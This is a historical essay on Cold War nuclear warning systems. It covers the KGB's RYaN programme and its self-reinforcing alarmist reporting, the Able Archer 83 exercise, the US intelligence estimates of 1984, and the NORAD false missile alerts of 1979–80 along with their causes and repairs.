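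Grabo expected analysts to argue about the evidence. She recommended Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence comes in, because using it made them judge how much each report bore on a particular course of action. She also wanted minority views to reach the leaders, since in past failures the minority had more often than not been right. She rejected the idea that warning analysts should always assume the worst, because analysts who did so would soon lose all credibility. RYaN, by contrast, began from the worst case. Shapkin said that the KGB had concentrated on a surprise nuclear attack because it was the most dangerous way a war could start. Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, complained that this was too narrow and wanted the services to watch for other ways a war could start, such as a crisis in Central Europe.

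Grabo accepted that some dangers deserve a warning even when they are unlikely. She thought a judgement in early December 1941 that Japan had a 10 per cent chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed. She argued that analysts should state the low probability along with the danger. A list of signs without weights gives them no way to do this.

The American system had failures too. China intervened in Korea within months of the Watch Committee's creation, and Grabo counts this among the classic cases of inadequate warning or response. The Americans also never agreed on a set of key indicators. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting of US military planners who all wanted an unmistakable sign of impending war. Each officer proposed one and the others rejected it, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they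 began.

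## How did the warning programme feed leaders' fears?

RYaN's lists went to officers abroad, most of whom did not believe that an attack was coming. One of these officers was Oleg Gordievsky, Britain's spy in the KGB's London station, who called the programme "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". By his account, Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, became alarmed by their reports, and demanded more. Schaefer and colleagues compare his account with the East German files.

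### How the loop worked

Soviet leaders feared an attack before the warning programme produced any reports. Fischer writes that Andropov bluntly told the KGB's conference in May 1981 that the United States was already preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would watch for it together. From the start, then, the officers were looking for signs of preparations that their chairman had told them were under way.

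On 17 February 1983 headquarters cabled the head of the London station that this work had "acquired an especial degree of urgency". The cable came with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, such as finding out how much blood the blood banks held. The KGB's main concern was time. A missile launched from the United States left about 20 minutes to react. The KGB calculated that the Pershing II, an American missile due in West Germany late that year, would need only four to six minutes to reach distant Soviet targets. If spies learned of a decision to attack, Soviet leaders would gain days to react. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board notes that the Pershing's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

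The KGB expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the attack. It told its stations to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new, which meant a routine report could arrive after the war had started.

According to the board, none of the London officers who did the political reporting for RYaN thought an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. They also thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters, but the station kept sending them. In March 1984 it cabled Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority message "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for over three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after listening to a BBC report. The station also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because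 Moscow had asked about blood drives.

Headquarters treated this material as evidence and praised the report on blood donors as especially interesting. It also found a NATO document that called for better communications in a crisis, and sent it to London, describing it as another significant sign of preparations for an attack. London's reports gave no context and, as was usual in the KGB, no specific sources, so a newspaper story could look like intelligence from an agent.

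Praise alone can increase alarm. Suppose British newspapers carry forty items a month that match something on the KGB's list, and the London officers forward four of them. After being praised, they forward twelve. An analyst in Moscow sees the number of warning signs triple, although nothing in Britain has changed. To recognise that only the reporting had changed, the analyst would need to know how many matching items the officers had left out before.

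The evidence for the loop is good but narrow. The board's examples concern one station, mostly date from March 1984, and probably come from Gordievsky. He published only the first page of the February 1983 instructions in the original Russian, and the rest in his own side's English translation. KGB annual reports and files from Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and East Germany support his general account. Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington at the time, also recalled that RYaN material from the stations went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. But no published document shows that a particular report made a Soviet leader more afraid.

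### Why nobody broke the loop

The board says the February 1983 instructions were the first time the KGB had required officers to report when they found nothing. But an officer had little to gain by writing such a report. Headquarters praised reporting on blood donors, called Czechoslovak reporting on the US emergency management agency "priceless", and ranked its allies by how much they contributed, with Prague first and East Berlin second. The board mentions no praise for a report that found the West calm.

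Missing a real attack could end a career. In 1941 Stalin received detailed warnings of the German invasion, ignored them, and afterwards blamed his intelligence services. Fischer suggests that the KGB of the 1980s wanted to avoid becoming the scapegoat again, though he admits nobody can prove it. In January 1984 Vladimir Kryuchkov told a conference of his foreign intelligence officers that they must not fail to notice preparations for an attack. An officer in London risked nothing by forwarding a story about blood donors, but could have suffered badly for dismissing a sign that turned out to be real.

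Doubters therefore mostly kept quiet. The London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow sent reminders. Headquarters could put missing reports down to laziness, so it learned nothing from them about what the officers thought. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf, whose service built a monitoring centre for the programme, wrote in his memoirs that he had found the whole effort "a burdensome waste of time" but that such orders were not open to discussion.

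The KGB saw some of the danger. In August 1984 its officers told the East Germans that they would give stations abroad individual tasks instead of the full list of signs, partly to keep the list secret and partly to avoid "boilerplate language" in the replies. The KGB had just set up a new division for RYaN, with 50 of the 300 posts set aside for the programme. According to Wolf's note of the meeting, one of its sections would assess continually "whether certain developments actually constitute a crisis or not". This might have helped, but under the same plan other departments had to remove anything that could identify a source before the new division saw a report. This protected agents but made it harder for the division to tell whether five reports came from five people or from one newspaper.

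Nate Jones thinks the KGB may have created the division in response to false alerts in November 1983. No document confirms this.

Accounts of the programme's decline differ. The board, which again seems to rely largely on Gordievsky, says the urgency had faded by mid-1984. When London's acting station chief raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend answered with "a strong Russian expletive". Fischer objects that RYaN was expanding in these months. Both accounts may be right, because an organisation can keep hiring for a task after its senior staff have stopped believing in it.

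Twenty monthly summaries survive from August 1986 to April 1989. The one for September 1987 covered the plans to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, under the usual heading about signs of a surprise nuclear attack. In 1989 the programme still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities, although officers were by then reporting calm every month. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, called it "window dressing" that amounted to regular reports that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

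### Able Archer 83

In the second week of November 1983, NATO held an exercise that looked much like what RYaN's watchers were searching for. In Able Archer, a yearly exercise, headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was the last part of a larger series called Autumn Forge. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the planners' fictional war, which began in Yemen and drew in the superpowers through the forces they backed there and in Syria and Iran. In the script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO answered with its own chemical weapons, and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe.

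The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, and the board identified several features that were new:

- Staff used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on messages from headquarters to the units below. In October a NATO school in Bavaria had trained more than fifty officers in the new message format.
- In earlier years the script had NATO's forces at general alert throughout. In 1983 messages sent before the exercise moved them, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert.
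- Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The planners had also intended to give large roles to the US defence secretary and the country's top military officer, and small ones to the president and vice-president, but they changed this part of the script beforehand. The simulated climb through the alert stages was probably the most worrying change for anyone watching for war preparations. Earlier exercises had started with NATO already on a war footing, but this one simulated the transition that RYaN's officers were supposed to detect.

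The exercise also matched entries in the KGB's catalogue. Besides the troop airlift and the new communications, Jones points to the entry on protective suits, which staff in the exercise wore against imaginary chemical weapons. The surviving catalogue dates from 1984 and its compilers may have had Able Archer in mind, which makes the match less impressive. But other events that autumn also resembled preparations for war. American bases had tightened their security after a bomb killed US marines in Beirut in October, and messages between London and Washington had increased because the United States had just invaded Grenada, a former British colony.

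Gordievsky says that on the night of 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters sent an urgent cable to its stations in Western Europe, wrongly reporting that American forces in Europe had gone on alert. Headquarters offered three possible explanations: the Beirut bombing, forthcoming army manoeuvres, or the start of a countdown to a nuclear attack. It asked the stations to confirm the alert and say which was right. This was better practice than the catalogue's, since two of the three explanations were harmless. However, the cable is missing from the collection of KGB documents that Gordievsky later published, and nobody else has produced the text.

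The evidence of what Soviet forces did is firmer because it comes largely from American monitoring. According to the board, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the air forces stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archers. American intelligence records released in 2021 suggest that the commander of the Soviet 4th Air Army ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The alert was over by 11 November.

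American officers saw only fragments of this at the time. The halt in flying had lasted nearly a week before they noticed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany, and the halt did not seem strange because it overlapped with a Soviet national holiday. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their readiness. He recommended that American forces not raise theirs, and they did not.

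The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told Perroots that Moscow might fear an attack, so he could not have weighed that danger. If he had advised an alert, American bases would really have gone on alert in the same week that the KGB was asking its officers to confirm one. An accurate report from any of those officers would have supported the worst of the three explanations.

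### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The board concluded that the Soviet Union was "genuinely worried by Able Archer", and that some of its forces were preparing either to strike first or to retaliate against an attack launched under cover of the exercise. It admitted that the depth of the worry was "difficult to gauge". Jones also takes the danger seriously. The best evidence the board and Jones have is the air alert, because moving nuclear weapons out of storage is risky and expensive if the aim is only propaganda.

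Statements by Soviet officials support them too. On the day the alert ended, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares". Sergei Tarasenko, who had worked in the Soviet foreign ministry, said in 1993 that in late 1983 he had seen a secret KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike. His superiors responded rather mildly, asking for political ways to counter the threat, and he and his colleagues proposed leaking that Moscow knew of the American plans.

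Miles rejects the idea that the Able Archer exercise nearly caused a war, and cites Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff and Beatrice Heuser as fellow sceptics. They rely on archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries and on interviews with policymakers there. Miles argues that RYaN was too undeveloped in 1983 to have set off a crisis. A Stasi summary dated 7 November, the day the exercise began, fits his view. In it, Kryuchkov is reported as saying that work on RYaN was continuing but that no central decisions had yet been made. Fischer adds that an American expert asked several senior Soviet political and military officials about Able Archer, and none had heard of it.

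The sceptics can also cite what the leaders said in private. When Andropov told the East Germans in 1981 that Washington did not want to start a war, he added, "Maybe I am wrong". In January 1983, as Soviet leader, he told his Warsaw Pact allies that it was hard to say where blackmail ended and real preparation for war began. In June he warned Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador to Moscow, that war might come "through miscalculation" rather than evil intent. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, was more confident, telling the Politburo in May 1983 that he thought the Americans "wouldn't dare to use nuclear missiles" without enough reason, and that Canada, Britain, France and West Germany would also oppose a first strike.

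These remarks are strong evidence against a settled belief that an attack was coming, but they all date from before the autumn. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Four weeks later Andropov declared publicly that recent events had ended any illusion that American policy might improve. In September the Soviet satellite warning system also falsely reported a missile attack. Gromyko could have changed his mind by November, though nothing shows that he did.

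The most useful documents are missing or censored. No researcher has found the RYaN report for November 1983, and censors have removed much of the board's account of what Soviet forces did. Andropov was seriously ill that month and missed the holiday celebrations on 7 November, so the leaders may have held important conversations at his bedside and left no record. In its summary for November 1987, the KGB calmly wrote that NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war during that year's Able Archer, but nobody can say whether its assessment four years earlier was as sober.

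The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike in the early 1980s, at least as a possibility, and that air units in East Germany and Poland prepared for nuclear war during the exercise. There is very little evidence that the Politburo expected an attack that week or considered launching one. The alert could still have been dangerous, because armed aircraft and nervous commanders can cause an accident without any decision in Moscow. Fischer himself moved some way towards the sceptics. In 1997 he headed his conclusion "The War Scare Was for Real", but after reading the East German files he wrote that the "stark tone" of Gordievsky's cables had mesmerised most commentators, himself most of all.

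### The American estimates of 1984

In May and August 1984, the US intelligence agencies issued two special estimates, which are joint assessments for the president and his senior advisers. In both, they judged, in nearly the same words, that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". The agencies interpreted Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant to turn Western opinion against the new American missiles and put President Reagan on the defensive in an election year.

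This hypothesis was reasonable, because Moscow had run a long campaign against the missiles and the analysts saw no general mobilisation of Soviet forces. The board objected less to the conclusion than to the analysts' confidence in it and how they had reached it.

The May estimate admitted that the agencies had inadequate information about the mind-set of the Soviet leaders, but still stated firmly what those leaders believed. Deep in the text it conceded that the fear might be real, but its main judgements did not reflect this. It argued that by alerting only selected air units, Moscow had shown that it did not expect an attack. But the board found that analysts had apparently treated missing information as evidence of calm, by assuming that any unit they knew nothing about was at normal readiness.

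The August estimate listed many unusual military activities in the Warsaw Pact and gave nearly every one its own ordinary explanation. The board suspected that some of these explanations were wrong. For example, the estimate attributed the appearance of high-level command posts to a single exercise, but the posts were still operating long after it ended. Explaining each activity separately also hid the possibility that the activities had a common cause.

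Other officials had warned that the fear might be genuine. Early in 1984 the British Foreign Office raised its concern with the US State Department, where an intelligence officer wrote a sceptical briefing to "discourage the British", as he put it. In June William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff about a "stunning array of indicators". The staff pointed out that many of the Soviet measures were expensive, which suggested that the concern behind them was real. When the agencies drafted the August estimate, the national intelligence officer for warning thought its judgements too categorical. The rules did not let him comment in the estimate, so he sent its drafter a separate memorandum.

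The board wanted the analysts to set out several explanations, with a rough probability for each and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. However, the sceptics' research supports the conclusions of the 1984 estimates more than the board did. If Miles is right, the analysts were broadly correct that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war. This would have been partly luck, since the analysts acknowledged that they had little evidence about the leaders' thinking.

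### Two systems misreading each other

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do, misled both governments. Soviet war plans had long included an attack on NATO that began under cover of an exercise, so Soviet officers looked for the same trick in Able Archer. American officials knew they had no plan to attack and found it hard to imagine that anyone believed otherwise. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, doubted that Moscow could fear a strike because he thought the idea of one was preposterous. Reagan took the reports more seriously, but he still told McFarlane, "I don't see how they could believe that".

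Few American analysts knew what their own forces had been doing. From February 1981 US aircraft flew towards the Soviet border at irregular intervals and turned back at the last minute, in what Fischer describes as a programme of psychological warfare. In the spring of 1983 forty ships exercised in the north-west Pacific, and navy aircraft carried out a mock bombing run over a small Soviet-occupied island. Only a small circle in the White House and the Pentagon knew about the programme, and a former official recalled that "nothing was written down". The May 1984 estimate acknowledged that it had not compared American and Soviet military moves in detail, so analysts were trying to explain Soviet reactions without knowing what the Soviets were reacting to.

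American intelligence may even have fed RYaN directly, through double agents who pretended to spy for the Soviet side. The board quotes the FBI as saying that US agencies had given some of them material that could suggest an American plan to strike first. Double agents also reported that Warsaw Pact services were urgently looking for signs of a Western attack, but nobody connected these reports with the American warning system's list of indicators.

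Warning staff on each side also took the other side's precautions as signs of hostility. In March 1984 the Politburo decided not to lend army trucks and soldiers for the harvest, for the first time since 1968, so that combat units would stay ready. Casey's warning staff included the decision among its signs that Soviet policy was growing more aggressive. The August estimate attributed it to long-standing Soviet plans. A 1989 commentary by the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates, said instead that Moscow had worried that the West might attack while the army's trucks were away in the fields.

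## Why did American computers report Soviet attacks, and how were the errors caught?

The KGB and the American intelligence agencies misjudged each other over months, but American crews watching for missiles had only minutes to assess a warning. Between November 1979 and June 1980, their computers falsely reported a mass Soviet attack four times.

### The path of a warning

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, assessed missile warnings from a post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the order in which NORAD's sensors would detect an attack. Infrared satellites would report first, shortly after launch. Two radars called Pave Paws, on the east and west coasts, would detect missiles from submarines within minutes. Radars in Greenland,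 Alaska and England would detect missiles from the Soviet Union several minutes later, and a radar in North Dakota would detect them near the end of their flight. Land-based missiles took half an hour to arrive, but those launched from submarines could arrive sooner.

The radars provided independent confirmation, which means checking an alarm against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. The military calls this dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar will find no missile there. Warning satellites can also check a radar that registers a dead satellite as a warhead, because a dead satellite has no burning motor for them to detect. A second report should raise a leader's belief in an attack more if each sensor is rarely wrong and no single cause could produce false alarms from both.

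Three command posts besides NORAD received warnings: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data straight to all four posts. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer in Nebraska could therefore check a NORAD report of a submarine attack against both the satellites and the radars. If NORAD reported missiles from Soviet territory, he could at first check only the satellites.

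NORAD's computers also sent a message down the lines continuously so that the other posts could tell the lines were working. This precaution contributed greatly to the alarms of 1980.

### Three kinds of conference

When the data were threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts joined a conference call. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference and counted how often officers had held each one.

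| Conference | Who took part | How often it met |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 1979: 1,544 routine, 78 for possible threats. First half of 1980: 2,159 routine, 69 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Four times in 1979 and 1980 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Never |

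The routine conferences, about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, dealt with harmless detections and with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. About four of the 147 possible threats in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. Because no real attack ever came, the officers' extensive practice was all in dismissing alarms.

Hart and Goldwater blamed the number of alerts on a compromise over the satellites' detection threshold. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. The senators called this balance "a continuing problem".

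Nobody kept good records of the errors that came from the computers themselves. NORAD's spokesmen thought that a computer or communications device sent out false information two or three times a year. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, national security adviser Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since the first missile-warning radars began operating in 1960. Two or three errors a year would have added up to dozens by then, so his count probably left out most of the errors that staff dismissed at once.

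### Real objects mistaken for missiles

One of the seven probably came in October 1960, when the new radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and the system reported a missile attack. Staff quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A radar echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. A radar that sends out many pulses a second can mistake that echo for the echo of a later pulse and place the object much closer than it is. This may have happened at Thule.

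Nineteen years later, radars were still reporting harmless objects as threats. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon connected William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to a threat assessment conference. A west coast radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land about 280 kilometres off Oregon. The rules called for a further conference, code-named NUCFLASH, that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The duty officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted impact time passed. The radar had tracked a spent rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

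Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar was working and had found a real object, so in one sense the confidence was justified. But somebody woken at four in the morning could easily mistake confidence that the sensor worked for confidence that it had found a missile.

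The order in which sensors reported a threat could also expose an error. In June 1978 the North Dakota radar reported a threat because of a computer mistake, and a conference took seven minutes to resolve it. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had been very unlikely from the start because this radar was one of the last in the detection sequence. Other sensors should have detected real missiles first.

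Real launches could also cause alarm. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included a missile whose possible landing area covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a war, began to roll. The threat assessment conference called in response ended after five minutes, when the missiles came down in the Soviet Far East. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) thought that calling the conference had been prudent.

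### A simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed an all-out Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400, and more than 200 seemed to come from submarines.

NORAD staff were testing the command's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data passed into the live warning display. Nobody could explain why, and NORAD was never able to reproduce the failure. In March 1980 its commander, General James Hartinger, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers, drawing on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and later accounts, including *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), repeat this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion.

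The difference affects which repairs would work, because a rule or a label can stop a technician from picking up the wrong tape but can't close an unknown path between test software and live screens. NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer. Its officers told Senator Hart that the request had failed for "lack of funds".

The system sent the false warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum that Odom forwarded within two weeks (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). By Brown's account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the warning did not match the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, which were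 working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the interval at eight minutes. Either figure would leave a comfortable margin before a missile from Siberia arrived, but not before one from a submarine. The coastal warning system of the late 1960s could give only three to seven minutes' notice of a submarine launch.

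Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces moved. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. But Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) says both forces were on full alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his account is the better evidence because he was writing in secret soon after the event, with the military's reports available to him.

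Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about it. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the tone of the reply was insulting. He told other American officials that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. Soviet leaders therefore knew before RYaN began in 1981 that a computer error could cause American military aircraft to take off.

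### The failing chip of 1980

A faulty multiplexer caused the alarms of 1980. This small computer turned the results from the computers that analysed sensor data, which worked correctly, into messages for the other command posts. The messages had fields for the number of missiles launched from land and from submarines. To test the lines, NORAD sent messages in the same format as for a real attack, with zeros in those fields.

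A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began replacing some zeros with twos, so a count that should have been 000 became 002 or 200. The usual computer codes for 0 and 2 differ by only one bit (0000 and 0010), so a single faulty switch could turn a 0 into a 2. The errors appeared in random spaces and at random posts.

The chip could cause an alarm only because of two weaknesses in the design. First, NORAD tested the lines with messages that the fault could turn into reports of an attack, whereas a row of letters would have turned into gibberish. Second, no program compared the outgoing message with the results it was based on. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed the alarms to "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the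 false missiles, and the staff could not see what they were sending to everybody else.

The first error came on 28 May, when a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody moved any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but in less than two minutes SAC ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. The later times come from Brown's account to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first error, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly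 already landed.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, everyone at the command posts already believed the data were wrong, and he wanted to end the incident by making sure they all knew it. But a threat assessment conference automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

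In Washington, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position and stopped there, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. None of SAC's own aircraft taxied. *The New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had received word of the alarm. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

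The next day, Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that nobody yet knew what had put the missiles on the screens. NORAD installed a program to intercept any repeat of the error, then ran the live system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and trace it. The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new program did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles while the Pentagon's showed six, and bomber crews started their engines. A test on the live system had also produced a false attack seven months earlier.

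NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists the incident among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that officers kept it below that level. The senators' count matches the memorandum.

Engineers from several companies and laboratories later examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip had caused the June alarms, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

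### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House official who later ran the CIA. Gates says that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everybody to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

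In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the alarm in Gates's account to November 1979, but Kimball and Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, date it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the figure of 2,200 looks like a product of the faulty chip. Gates says that exercise tapes caused the alarm, which is the popular explanation for the November one, so he may have combined the two. If the June date is right, the president's adviser was preparing for a nuclear war during an alarm that all the command posts rejected within minutes.

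### Designed checks and luck

Officers caught the errors mainly through checks planned in advance. Engineers had given SAC and the Pentagon direct lines from the satellites and the coastal radars, so a fault in NORAD's computers could not hide what those sensors had detected. In both November and June, the boards that showed the false missiles also showed the sensors' own displays, which were empty. Officers could also ask the people at the radars. NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world whenever an alarm came in, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). In November 1979, staff at the radar sites confirmed that they saw no attack.

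Other clues were less dependable. In June the command posts compared their screens and found that they disagreed, but only because the chip happened to corrupt each message differently. In November all of them had shown the same simulated attack. The numbers in June also followed no sensible pattern, and an officer in the Pentagon could tell that 220 missiles had not just landed. The November data came from a test designed to resemble a real attack, and the staff at NORAD could not tell at first that it was false. Recognising an implausible attack takes judgement, as it did for the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, and a more realistic error would show fewer signs of being false.

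Wright attributes some of the scepticism in November to low political tension. Low tension cannot explain the scepticism in June, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan by then and relations were much worse. Nobody knows how the same officers would have behaved in a direct confrontation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that in a more serious crisis they might have been jumpier and sent the bombers into the air. William Perry, a former defence secretary, asks what would have happened if such a false alarm had come during the Cuban missile crisis.

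Sagan and Wright also worry about a real Soviet test launch during a false alarm, because the sensors would then have detected an actual missile. The chance was small for any one alarm, and a single test missile would look very different from 2,000. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put the number of Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If they were spread evenly, the chance of one during the 33 minutes of the June alarm was about 1 in 300. The satellites' other detections add to the risk. At the rate of early 1980, the chance of a detection serious enough for a conference on a possible threat in the same period was about 1 in 115. Both risks would rise in a crisis if the Soviet Union exercised its forces more often.

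Officials drew different conclusions from the same events. After November, Brown told Carter that the system offered "considerable reassurance", but after June he wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war, and argued that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the machines. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

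The senators were right that the United States was not close to war. No president was asked for a decision, and starting a bomber's engines does not launch an attack. But SAC moved its crews before the command posts had finished assessing the warning, and the Soviet Union might have detected those movements. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official would only say that he hoped the Soviet side had the same safeguards.

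False alarms could also make a missed attack more likely. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the June data were wrong, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began the same way. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead somebody to ignore a true one.

### The repairs

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". In the end, the Defense Department, a task force of outside computer experts, the Senate and the GAO all examined the failures, and NORAD made several changes.

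NORAD had failed to get money for a separate test facility before the November alarm. After the alarm it got the money and built one in Colorado Springs for $16 million, to keep test data off the live screens. The facility had computers equivalent to those in the mountain, so engineers could try out new software without touching the warning system. It began limited work in September 1980, less than a year after the alarm.

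NORAD also stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings and used ordinary test messages instead. It added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending, and an alarm that went off whenever a message contained a missile count. New programs tracked each message through the system to confirm that it came out unchanged.

One of the new safeguards was a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division, and a different remainder means the message changed on the way. The check can catch a fault like the one in June only if the sending computer calculates the remainder before the message reaches the multiplexer. If the multiplexer calculated it after changing a zero to a two, the wrong number would pass the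 check.

Engineers also inspected more than 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors that no alarm had revealed.

Other changes were to the procedures officers followed. The command posts kept a telephone line open so that officers could overrule a false display at once. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data from the sensors. NORAD's commander had to approve every warning message before it went out. These rules made false alarms less likely to spread, but in a real attack they would use up some of the few minutes available.

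Congress also debated the deeper causes of the false alarms. Hart and Goldwater complained that four Air Force commands shared the management of the system, and that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules as payroll computers. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. By 1981 the system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, was five years late. GAO traced the delay to divided management and to a 1970 order that NORAD use standard military computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived.

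In February 1985 an Air Force officer wrote in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the computers had "performed flawlessly" since a thorough test in November 1980. Bowsher contradicted him that September. He told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped". He did not say how many false events had occurred or how far they had spread.

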